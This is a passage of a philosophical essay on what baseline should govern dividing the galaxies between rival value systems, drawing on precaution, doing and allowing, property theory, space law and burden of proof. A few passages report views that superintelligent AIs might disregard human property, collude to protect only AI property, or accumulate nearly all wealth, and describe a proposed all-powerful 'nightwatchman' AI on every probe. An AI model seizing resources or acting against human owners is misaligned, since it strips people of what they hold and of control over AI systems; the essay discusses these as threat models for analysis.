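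Less extreme views also differ on whether an empty cosmos is better than a settled one. Suppose settlement will lead either to a great good or to an evil of the same size, and evils deserve w times the weight of goods. Settlement is then better than emptiness on average only if the probability of the good outcome is above w/(w + 1). MacAskill estimates that w is between about four and ten, which puts this threshold between 80 and 91 per cent. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding suffering would require certainty of the good outcome.

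One defence of emptiness as a neutral baseline is that it harms nobody, because people who never exist can't miss anything. This relies on something like the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an act harms a person only if they would have been better off without it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) observe in *The Paralysis Argument* that many philosophers reject this account, and space settlement gives another reason to doubt it. The people tortured in a monstrous galaxy might exist only because somebody settled it. It is hard to see how they could have been better off never existing, so the account seems unable to count their torture as a harm of the settlement.

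Someone who defends leaving the cosmos empty could hold instead that creating a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, while failing to create a happy life is bad for nobody. This would make the empty cosmos a safe baseline. But this moral view is contested, and its supporters would be a party to any dispute over the galaxies, so adopting their baseline would mean taking their side in advance.

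### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, perhaps "doing nothing" should mean merely allowing things to happen.

MacAskill and Mogensen explain the distinction with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from a rising tide, and the only quick route is a narrow path where someone is walking. Most people think it would be wrong to run over the walker, even though the five will otherwise drown. Part of the explanation is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. Shelly Kagan noticed that this doctrine is not enough, because driving on would also actively save five people. The explanation needs a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit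 them by the same amount.

In the example, the distinction seems to favour stopping now. To recreate the starting state or the never-acted world, the state would have to take galaxies from B's supporters, whereas standing aside merely allows them to expand. But the state sold B's supporters the engine they are using. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictatorship, knowing that the dictator will otherwise buy them elsewhere. They think the trader should refuse, and that a person can do harm even when it comes about through someone else's voluntary act. If so, the state may already be doing harm through B's expansion, and standing aside now would not turn this into merely allowing it.

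*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a narrower idea of causing harm, since people might blame an arms trader but would not blame every supply chain that made a murder possible. The narrower idea would probably excuse the firm that sold the state its steel, but it is less clear that it would excuse the state.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to draw the line between making something happen and allowing it more exactly. He considered all the ways a person could have moved, which he called their behaviour space, and looked for the weakest fact about their behaviour that would complete an explanation of the outcome. The person made the outcome happen if that fact rules out most of the ways they could have moved, and allowed it if the fact leaves most of them open. Suppose a swimmer drowns and a bystander did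 not throw a rope. Nearly every way the bystander could have moved would have ended in the same death, so the bystander allowed it.

Staying still usually counts as allowing a harm rather than making it happen, but Bennett described an exception. An earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Almost any movement would save the victim, so the first person makes the death happen by lying still.

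An empty cosmos may be a similar exception. If space travel takes as little energy as Forethought estimates, most of the ways billions of people could behave over the next million years would involve somebody leaving and settling elsewhere. Only a narrow range would keep every galaxy empty, so on Bennett's analysis humanity would be making the cosmos empty if it stayed that way. A small company, by contrast, merely allows others to take the galaxies it does not claim, because they will do so almost whatever it does.

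Bennett's treatment of stillness has many critics. In another case that MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room while electric dust settles, closes a circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's analysis implies that Henry made Bill's death happen, but most people would probably say that he let Bill die. It is also unclear how to count the options open to a whole civilisation.

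### Can a government do nothing?

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that the distinction between acts and omissions fails for governments, even if it works for individuals. They assume for the sake of argument that each execution prevents about eighteen murders, but accept that the evidence for this may be wrong. One critic found that the evidence became much weaker without Texas, which executes more people than any other state.

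Opponents of the death penalty often say that an execution is a killing by the state, whereas a murder the state failed to deter is only an omission. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government always has some policy on murder, and that forgoing executions is as much a choice as using them. Likewise, they say, a court that rejects a homeowner's complaint about a factory's smoke gives the factory a right to pollute. They also imagine an absolute monarch who writes all the laws on homicide and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims a private person's freedom not to intervene. Her claim makes no sense, because her laws help determine how many people die.

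They add that the best reasons for the distinction don't apply to governments. A duty to help everyone in danger would leave individuals very little freedom, but officials lose no personal freedom when citizens ask them to act against domestic violence.

An authority with power over space settlement would be in the monarch's position. If it never ruled on B, B's supporters could take whatever they could reach, so its silence would amount to inclusion. Banning all settlement or giving everything to A would also be a policy. This reasoning covers only bodies with such power, so a private company could still say that it had done nothing. It is unclear whether anyone has a legal claim to govern other galaxies.

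The argument is stronger on responsibility than on how bad different choices are. A government may be responsible for the harms it permits even if they are not as bad as the ones it inflicts, particularly those it inflicts on purpose. Sunstein and Vermeule respond that it is hard to say what a government intends when voters, legislators and judges all shape its policies over a long process. They admit that they will not persuade people who apply the distinction between inflicting and permitting harm to governments and also refuse to let large numbers of lives override it. Such a person could consistently think it worse for a government to grant B a galaxy than to fail to stop B from taking one. But the distinction concerns how a harm comes about, and deciding whether B's ownership of the galaxy is a harm at all still requires a baseline.

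### Starting from a particular agent

In *It Might Have Been* (2006), the legal scholar Douglas Kysar accepts that precaution depends on who is acting, and thinks this is its main merit. He says that no serious supporter of precaution ignores the benefits it gives up. In his view, critics overlook that precaution treats a political community as a distinct agent, with a special responsibility to judge its own actions in light of other societies and generations. He compares it to the medical rule "first, do no harm", which reminds doctors that their own actions carry a particular moral weight. He quotes Sunstein and Vermeule's phrase that policy is "hostage to what the facts turn out to show", and objects that this kind of cost-benefit reasoning leaves no room for collective responsibility.

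Kysar developed the idea in his book *Regulating from Nowhere* (2010). In a passage quoted in legal scholar Jonathan Adler's "The Challenge of Regulating Objectively" (*The New Atlantis*, 2011), Kysar argues that regulators should do more than satisfy people's existing preferences. They should also ask what their community owes its own members, including those not yet born, and what it owes foreign communities and other forms of life.

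On this view, different agents can have different baselines without any of them being mistaken. A state deciding about galaxies could ask what it would be responsible for, and take the world without its involvement as its baseline. This is a reasonable way for one state to judge its own conduct, but it doesn't help two states agree on a division. A's and B's supporters would each treat the other side's expansion as part of the baseline. A single community that included both groups would have to decide what its obligations were before it could find its baseline, and much of the groups' disagreement is about those obligations.

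Adler objects that a baseline without intervention ignores changes that would happen anyway. Demand for food, for example, will keep rising whether or not governments allow genetically modified crops. Rival settlers would pose a more serious version of this problem. Kysar also relies on regulators applying precaution flexibly and revising their decisions as they learn more. This is a good answer to critics who portray the principle as a crude ban, but it would not help if nobody could revise the first division of the galaxies.

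### The Paralysis Argument

The doctrine of doing and allowing faces a further problem when the effects of an action are vast and unpredictable. MacAskill and Mogensen begin with a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, whose actions affect other people. Some people will die in road accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will avoid accidents that would have killed them. The driver can't predict any of this, and has no reason to think the harms will outnumber the benefits.

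MacAskill and Mogensen compare such a drive to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills somebody, and whoever rolls the dice wins a dollar. People who think it is worse to harm than to fail to benefit should refuse to roll. Suppose that doing harm counts −2, providing a benefit counts +1, and merely allowing a harm or a benefit counts −1 or +1. An action that indirectly causes n deaths and prevents n others scores −n, while allowing the same deaths and rescues scores 0. The more far-reaching the action, the stronger the case against it, so it seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to give up at least one of the principles behind it.

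If the argument were applied to space settlement, n would be enormous. MacAskill and Mogensen note that the Earth will support complex life for roughly another billion years, whereas people who spread through the universe would have about 100 trillion years before the stars died. Every potential settler would have a very strong reason to stay at home, and if all of them did, the cosmos would remain empty. But the argument is weaker where effects are foreseeable. It assumes that harm is no more likely to follow from acting than from staying still, and nobody could say that about giving a galaxy to a known sadist or about stopping a known sadist.

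Bennett's analysis raises another difficulty, because a person who sits still also brings about one particular history that would not otherwise have occurred. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this need not be true of the individual events in that history. Suppose sitting still leads to three events, and every alternative leads to only two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event would also happen under two thirds of the alternatives, so sitting still does not make it happen, even though no alternative produces all three. They are not fully confident that the argument recommends stillness, but they expect that whatever it recommended instead would be nearly as unappealing.

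This answer does not seem to work for an empty cosmos. If most alternatives to staying at home would lead people to settle nearly every galaxy, then each individual galaxy would be empty only because humanity stayed at home. Humanity would therefore be making each galaxy empty, as well as the cosmos as a whole.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term, and the published version of *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) also recommends this. The argument for paralysis assumes that an action's distant harms and benefits balance out, but actions aimed at improving the far future may be expected to do more good than harm. With the weights above, such an action would score above 0 if its expected benefits were more than twice its expected harms. A decision maker who accepted this duty would have to look for the best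 allocation of the galaxies, and would need as good a reason for leaving them alone as for giving them to anybody.

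## Do property theory and space law say who holds the cosmos by default?

If the galaxies already belonged to somebody, nobody would need to search for their best allocation. The owner's wishes would be the default, and anyone who wanted to override them would need a reason. On Earth, ownership often determines what counts as interference. For example, cutting down a tree wrongs your neighbour if the tree is hers, but not if it is yours.

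Philosophers disagree about whether resources that nobody has used yet belong to no one, to everyone together, or to each person in equal shares. The philosophers discussed here did not treat value systems as rival claimants, so the defaults below are inferences from their theories.

### If nobody owns the galaxies

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people own their labour and come to own the things they mix it with, such as acorns they gather or land they plough. He believed that God had given the Earth to humanity in common, but that people could claim parts of it without others' consent, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others and took no more than they could use before it spoiled.

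By default, then, the first group to work a galaxy would own it, and a value system would get a share only if its supporters were fast enough. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that grabbing unowned resources in the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that groups racing for territory might use up much of the resources they were trying to claim.

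It is also unclear how much a settler could claim through labour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same question arises over whether landing a probe on one planet would establish a claim to the rest of its galaxy.

Nozick also noticed that the "enough, and as good" rule may forbid every claim when supplies are finite. Eventually someone will find nothing left to take, and the last successful claimant broke the rule by putting them in that position. But if that claim was forbidden, the claimant before had already used up the last permissible one, and so broke the rule too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier claim, back to the first, even if the supply is 20 billion galaxies.

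Nozick therefore adopted a weaker condition, known as the Nozickian proviso. A claim may deprive other people of the chance to make their own, as long as it does not leave them worse off overall, and the claimant may compensate them to ensure this. The owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, but most private property passes the test because it makes society richer.

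But the proviso needs a baseline, because "worse off" is a comparison. Nozick compared private ownership with a world where things stay unowned and anyone can use them, and he admitted that the choice of baseline needed more investigation than he had given it. G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that this comparison ignores other possibilities, such as the people who lost out claiming the resource themselves, or everyone owning it jointly.

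Suppose A's supporters claim all 100 galaxies in the running example and give B's supporters nothing. The figure of 30 in the table is invented for illustration.

| Baseline | What B's supporters would have had | Their loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves Earth | 0 galaxies | 0 |
| Anyone may use a galaxy, but nobody may own one | The use of 30 | 30 |
| The two groups split the galaxies equally | 50 galaxies | 50 |
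| B's supporters claim everything first | 100 galaxies | 100 |

The claim satisfies the proviso under the first baseline and violates it under the others. If A's supporters offered 30 galaxies in compensation, they would satisfy the proviso under the first two. The proviso can't supply a baseline for dividing the cosmos, because it doesn't permit or forbid anything until someone has chosen one.

The proviso also protects rival claimants, whatever their values. A group with monstrous values could therefore hold a galaxy, but in Nozick's theory it would not own the people born there, and they would have rights against torture. These rights would not prevent a group from using its galaxies for something merely worthless.

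### If everyone owns the galaxies together

Cohen imagined an island with two inhabitants, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Able can grow more than enough food for both, while Infirm can grow nothing. Neither may use the land without the other's consent, so Able's talent does not entitle him to a larger share. Cohen used the case to ask whether people who own themselves could also live as equals. He concluded that joint ownership makes self-ownership nearly worthless, since Able can hardly do anything without Infirm's permission.

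If humanity jointly owned the cosmos, each of more than eight billion people would have a veto. A's supporters could block B's share and vice versa. The galaxies would stay unallocated until everyone agreed, so joint ownership makes deferral the default.

Locke thought it absurd to require everyone's consent, because people would have starved while they waited for it. This objection is strong for food but much weaker for distant galaxies, which nobody alive needs. A more serious difficulty is that one fanatic could block a division everyone else wanted. Future people, who may have the most at stake, could not use their vetoes at all.

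### If each person owns an equal share

Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), argued that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. People who take more owe the difference to a global fund, which pays those who have taken less. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), argued that people may acquire unowned resources only if they leave everyone else able to acquire an equally good share. He measures shares by the opportunity for well-being they provide, so a disabled person might be due more resources than other people.

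With about 20 billion reachable galaxies and 8.3 billion people, an equal share is about 2.4 galaxies. By Ord's estimates of the number of stars, that is between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars per person. If spacecraft could reach only a tenth of the speed of light, about 400 people would share each galaxy.

Equal shares give every value system resources in proportion to its number of supporters. If one person in a thousand held monstrous values, those people would receive about 20 million galaxies. In the running example, let b be the fraction of people who support B. A's supporters then get 100(1 − b) galaxies and B's get 100b. In scenario 1, where B is monstrous, the total value is 100 − 400b, which is positive only if fewer than a quarter of people support B. In scenario 2, where B is right, the total is 100b, so a small group with the correct values could save only a small part of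 what was at stake.

Dividing the cosmos would also require deciding who gets a share. If ten trillion people eventually had claims, there would be one galaxy for every 500 of them. If new people received shares as they arrived, a group could enlarge its portion by having many children or copying digital minds, but if they received nothing, the people alive at the time of the division would have taken everything from those who came later. Otsuka thinks each generation must leave the next an equally good opportunity to acquire resources, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent first division.

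### What space law provides

None of these theories matches current space law. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined. Article I calls the exploration and use of outer space "the province of all mankind". According to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), that phrase was meant to serve collective and future interests. Article I also leaves every state free to explore and use space. Under Article II, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation", whether by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or other means.

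These two articles let any state use space but bar states from acquiring any of it by first taking. They do not amount to joint ownership, because no state needs the others' permission to use space.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is closer to joint ownership. Article 11 calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars any state, company or person from owning those resources in place. It commits the parties to create an international regime that shares the benefits equitably, once exploitation is about to become feasible. Only 18 states ever joined, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

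American law gives more to whoever arrives first. Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, US citizens may own, use and sell resources they recover from asteroids and elsewhere in space. The act also states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Supporters often compare this approach to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws, according to 80,000 Hours.

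In the Artemis Accords of 2020, the United States and seven other countries likewise affirmed that extracting space resources does not inherently count as national appropriation. More than 40 countries have now signed, but the accords are not a binding treaty, and China and Russia are developing a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

Lawyers still dispute whether extraction is compatible with Article II, and whether the article binds private owners at all. California Globe points out that the treaty neither explicitly permits nor forbids private ownership, and calls for "space squatters" to settle land that belongs to nobody. The main reply is based on Article VI, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A government that recognised a company's title to part of Mars might itself be appropriating Mars by "other means". Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To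 Rethink Property Rights* describes a piece of Moon rock that a Cambridge gallery sold for just under $40,000. That sale does not raise the same problem, because a natural impact knocked the rock loose and nobody had to claim any of the Moon to get it.

The diplomats who wrote these texts were concerned with the Cold War and the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty sets no outer limit on "outer space", so Article II literally covers the Andromeda galaxy, but the Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty also has no procedure for dividing anything up, and any party can leave with a year's notice. Even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a party could launch a spacecraft to that star and withdraw from the treaty long before it arrived.

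The comparison with fishing also fails at this scale, because a fishing crew leaves the sea for others to use, while a group that used all of a star's matter would leave nothing. The right to use a galaxy forever would be almost as good as owning it. The treaty therefore offers a weak default against claiming galaxies and hardly protects anyone else from the first group to use them.

### Could shares in AI companies become shares in galaxies?

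Some people expect present wealth, especially shares in AI companies, to turn into ownership of galaxies. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, make the economic case for taking this seriously in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They accept that accumulated wealth has not made inequality grow without limit in the past, because tools need workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise.

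But if robots could do all work, extra robots would stay useful and this correction would disappear. Owners have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income in rich countries, and their share would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. They suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, income inequality might settle at about 0.95, compared with 0.63 for the highest national figure on record.

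Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the wealth gap could keep growing. Without a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with whoever is wealthiest at the transition, or with their heirs. In a note introducing their essay, Patel imagined the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". If wealth determined who got the galaxies, the average would still be 2.4 per person, but people with no wealth, including about a quarter of Americans, would get none.

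*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property survives only while someone powerful enough enforces it. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took it. A superintelligent AI would have little reason to hand over the universe because of an entry in a government database. Many such AIs might respect each other's property to avoid war but still exclude humans. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it gained power.

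The blogger Scott Alexander replied under the post that property might survive if AIs kept following their developers' instructions, as a good remote worker would. Present institutions could then develop into future ones, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. He defends this as only one of many scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes capture by a few owners as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance, and includes the joke that even the losers would own a moon.

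Critics of Trammell and Patel also question whether humans would remain the main owners. If AIs could hold property, they would probably invest better than people and could accumulate almost everything without stealing. Humans would then have great wealth for a while but little power, and people in that position have often had their property seized.

This dispute is mostly about what will happen. If Trammell and Patel are right, shareholders may end up owning the galaxies unless someone intervenes. Shareholder ownership would then be the expected result of present policy, but that would not show that shareholders have a right to the galaxies, or that people who propose a different division should bear the burden of proof.

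Governments could also create property in space deliberately. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In the epilogue, people receive tradable claims to space resources, under rules against slavery and torture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group kept this material out of the main text because it feared that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

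The epilogue soon drew criticism for tolerating permanent inequality. Because people could exchange their claims for assets on Earth, the rich could buy up the claims, much as a few investors gained control of Russian industry after citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. The inequality could affect not only luxury but also lifespan, since a person with 1,000 galaxies would have about 1,000 times as much usable energy as a person with one, and might be able to live 1,000 times as long.

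One proposed remedy is to forbid people from selling their shares. This would keep everyone's values represented, but it would also stop people from buying out the supporters of a value system they considered monstrous.

Readers of the Alignment Forum announcement *AI 2040 Plan A* disagreed about that danger. One objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative to tolerance was an all-out struggle over whose values would prevail, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their views within a few thousand years. A third reply pointed out that believers might ask their AIs to keep them faithful, in which case their values might never change.

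### Are existing entitlements a neutral starting point?

In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), sixteen years before *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein criticised the use of existing property as a baseline. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Sunstein argues that the justices' mistake was to choose the wrong baseline, whereas many lawyers think it was to overrule an elected legislature.

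The justices treated the common law of property and contract as the natural state of affairs. Leaving bakers to bargain under it therefore looked like neutral inaction, while limiting their hours looked like taking something from employers to give to workers. But government had also made the common law, through judges, and its rules affected how much bargaining power a baker had.

Sunstein contrasts this with *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), in which the Court upheld a minimum wage for women and described the absence of such a law as in effect "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". Paying a low wage looks like a subsidy only if the baseline is a wage that a worker can live on, so the Court had stopped treating the market wage as neutral.

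Sunstein's argument, like his later one with Vermeule about governments, applies to claims on galaxies, though he was not writing about space. A share certificate is valuable because courts enforce it, and a government that let AI investors turn their shares into ownership of galaxies would be making a new legal choice. That choice might be right, but it cannot serve as the default merely because it looks like leaving things alone.

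The best defense of settled expectations accepts that entitlements are legal choices and justifies them by their effects. People save, build and cooperate because they expect to keep what they have. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this expectation makes violent expropriation unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next once it becomes normal. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes giving AIs their own property so that they depend on the same system as humans and have a reason not to undermine it.

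This is a partial answer to the Aztec example, because a conqueror who relies on a property system has something to lose by breaking it. The answer works only if AIs think that robbing humans would put their own property at risk. If AIs could agree to protect only AI property, as *On Owning Galaxies* suggests, they might risk little by robbing humans.

Settled expectations are also a much stronger reason to protect houses, pensions and company shares than to protect claims to galaxies. Nobody has built anything in another galaxy, and very few people have made plans that depend on owning one. A government could respect all of an investor's property on Earth and still refuse to treat AI shares as a claim on Andromeda. But refusing may become harder to defend if governments wait. If investors start paying more for AI shares because they expect to own galaxies through them, and no government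 tells them otherwise, they can later say they relied on the existing rules.

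## Is excluding or including a value system the default?

If nobody owns the galaxies yet, a group that gets none of them has lost no property. That makes it look cautious to exclude B, the value system that is monstrous in scenario 1 and right in scenario 2. But B's supporters already exist and may be able to build spacecraft, so excluding them can also look like interference. People who see exclusion as cautious will put the burden of proof on B's supporters, and people who see it as interference will put it on B's opponents. The arguments on each side come mostly from drug regulation and political philosophy, so applying them to galaxies is an inference.

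### The case for exclusion

It seems fair to ask B's supporters for reassurance before giving them a galaxy. If an authority refuses them a share, they keep their homes, their savings and the freedom to live by their values on Earth, much as a company keeps its factories when a regulator rejects its new drug. As Sachs argues about companies, a burden of proof would also give B's supporters a reason to investigate their own plans, which they know better than anyone else. The possible victims may be people who do not exist yet and cannot object. In the running example, a galaxy under B also does three times as much damage in scenario 1 as it does good in scenario 2.

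The comparison with drugs fails because excluding one value system gives its share to another. When the FDA rejects a drug, patients go without it, but when the authority in the example excludes B, A gets all 100 galaxies, even though A has not passed a trial either. This is as if the FDA rejected one untested drug and prescribed another to every patient. Evidence that A is worthless at worst, while B might be monstrous, would be a good reason to treat them differently, but a burden of proof is meant to settle cases where such evidence is missing.

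The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay objected to asking anyone to prove that an act is harmless. According to a discussion of his work published by the Foundation for Economic Education, he argued that nobody can prove this, because harm may always appear later. Anyone can check a specific objection, so he concluded that the people who object should have to support it. B's supporters could not rule out every disaster in billions of years of history. Drug regulators, however, ask only for trials that meet a set standard, and accept that some danger remains. De Jasay's alternative also works better for some objections than for others. Anyone can check whether B's founding texts call for torture, but an objection about what the settlers' descendants will do in a million years is no easier to check than a promise of safety.

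### The case for inclusion

Liberal philosophers usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* defines the presumption of liberty as the view that a person may perform any feasible act without first showing that there is no sufficient reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) finds the idea in Locke and in John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "the burden of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". More recent supporters include Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls. An earlier version of the Stanford entry credits Gerald Gaus with naming it the Fundamental Liberal Principle.

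On this view, B's supporters may launch their ships like anyone else, and people who want to stop them must explain why. This would not give B's supporters permission to torture. Mill allowed society to restrict people to prevent harm to others, so B's opponents could justify stopping the ships by showing that B's settlers would commit such harm.

Gaus and his followers often defend the presumption of liberty with an example of Benn's. A man sits on a public beach, splitting one pebble with another. He owes nobody a justification, but a passer-by who handcuffed him to stop him would owe him one. Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that the example proves very little. A story in which only liberty is at stake trivially supports a presumption of liberty, and a story about any other single moral concern would support a presumption for that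 concern in the same way. Pebbles are also plentiful, whereas a group that settles a galaxy will probably keep everybody else out. If A's and B's supporters want the same galaxy, the presumption favours both groups and doesn't settle which should have it.

People's intuitions about liberty may also depend on how they learned the rules. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols tested what people assume about acts that no rule covers. People who had learned prohibitions tended to assume they were otherwise free to act, while those who had learned permissions tended to assume everything else was forbidden. Brennan and Freiman deny that the experiments show a nearly universal intuition in favour of liberty. The Outer Space Treaty contains both prohibitions and permissions.

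Even if the presumption is sound, it may not give B's supporters any galaxies. Isaiah Berlin held that people lack political liberty only when other human beings prevent them from reaching a goal. By that definition, B's supporters could be free to settle the cosmos without being able to afford a spacecraft. Other philosophers treat freedom as the effective power to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a country club that would admit a person who is too poor to join. She is free to join in Berlin's sense but lacks the power.

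Rawls accepted the presumption of liberty, but his default for income and wealth was an equal distribution. He allowed only inequalities that did the most for the worst-off. A galaxy is both a place to live and enormous wealth, so a liberal could start from either free settlement or equal shares.

### One treaty, described in two ways

Suppose a treaty gives A's supporters 70 galaxies and B's supporters 30. If B's supporters stayed at home, A's supporters would take all 100. If everyone settled freely, A's supporters would take 40 and B's supporters would take 60. For A's supporters, the treaty is a loss of 30 galaxies compared with the first case and a gain of 30 compared with the second.

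| Compared with | What the treaty does | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets nothing (A 100, B 0) | Gives B's supporters 30 galaxies | 120 worse | 30 better | B's supporters |
| Free settlement (A 40, B 60) | Keeps B's supporters out of 30 galaxies | 120 better | 30 worse | B's opponents |

Both rows describe the same ships going to the same galaxies. A licensing official would call the treaty a risky grant, while a believer in the presumption of liberty would call it a restriction. A rule against outcomes 50 or more below the baseline would forbid the treaty if the baseline is B getting nothing, but permit it if the baseline is free settlement.

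Existing law can determine what happens if nobody acts without determining who must justify what. A contributor to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2018) makes this point about the minimum wage. Where a minimum wage is already law, doing nothing keeps it in place, but someone who believes in the presumption of liberty would still ask its supporters to defend it. Similarly, a ban on B could stay in place if nobody acted, while the ban's supporters still owed everyone a reason for it. Before the first division, however, there may be no ban in place.

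The choice between the two burdens matters less if the standard of proof is modest. Suppose everyone agrees on the probability that B is monstrous. One rule admits B only if its supporters show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safe, and another excludes B only if its opponents show with 95 per cent confidence that it is monstrous. The two rules give different results whenever the probability is between 5 and 95 per cent. But a rule that requires 80 per cent confidence in B's safety excludes B in the same cases as a rule that excludes B if its opponents show more than a 20 per cent chance that it is monstrous. In the running example, 20 per cent is also the break-even point between including and excluding B.

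A dispute about who has the burden of proof can therefore be a dispute about how much evidence to require. This does not help people who can't put a number on the danger, because whoever has the burden loses if there is no usable evidence.

### Exclusion needs guards, and inclusion may need them too

Excluding B and securely including it would both require force, so the need for force doesn't make exclusion the intervention. To exclude B, somebody would have to stop its ships. If the ships were let go, somebody would have to guard B's galaxies, or a stronger group could take them.

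*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by Forethought in August 2026, argues that unguarded settlement may also be too dangerous to allow. One danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles within a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The paper cites an estimated probability of about 25 per cent that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger it deliberately. Settlers in one star system might also create enormous suffering, and their neighbours might be unable to intervene if defenders had the advantage. The threat of punishment would do little to prevent either, because civilisations in nearby galaxies could take millions of years to hear about it and prepare a response.

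Forethought's solution is to put an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on every probe that leaves the solar system. This "nightwatchman" would keep enough power to overcome anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industry and new AIs, probably audit the use of computing power, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would enforce a code that mainly protects property and forbids people from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Otherwise, settlers could govern themselves. Legitimate authorities, perhaps acting on a vote, could update the code until cosmic expansion put distant settlements out of contact.

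The scheme would have to work almost perfectly. The nightwatchmen must be in place by the time anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so with one nightwatchman per star, each one's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²¹.

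Forethought also describes several drawbacks. A bad code could become permanent. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could affect them all, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The surveillance would probably have to cover every large industrial facility. Switching the nightwatchmen off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact would limit the surveillance, but would leave later suffering unchecked. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

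*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers limiting the resources each civilisation may own, so that only an enforcer could do galaxy-wide damage. The author worries that such an enforcer would be "in deep tension with free will". Neighbours might instead agree to contain anyone who exceeded the limit, but a few civilisations could ignore the agreement and pool their resources. The author puts the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

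If inclusion and exclusion both need guards, the need for guards can't show which one is the intervention. But the guards would have different jobs. A nightwatchman would police what B's supporters did while letting them keep their galaxies. If it stopped their worst conduct, so that a galaxy under B was worth 0 in scenario 1 instead of −3, an equal split would be worth 50 in both scenarios. But a badly written code might also forbid whatever makes B valuable in scenario 2.

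Keeping B out permanently would require guards to police beliefs as well, on every settled world. Forethought expects values to drift as colonies grow apart, so some of A's settlers might eventually adopt B's values even if B's ships were stopped at the start. This is a strong reason to prefer restrictions on conduct, although it does not make inclusion neutral.

### Which mistake is easier to undo?

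Precaution often gives extra weight to mistakes that nobody can correct. If B's supporters received 50 galaxies and B turned out to be monstrous, somebody would have to retake them to correct the mistake. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests that basic physics favours defenders in space, though it is hard to say by how much. Strong defences could make the mistake almost permanent. B's settlers might change their minds, but nobody could undo the suffering that had already happened.

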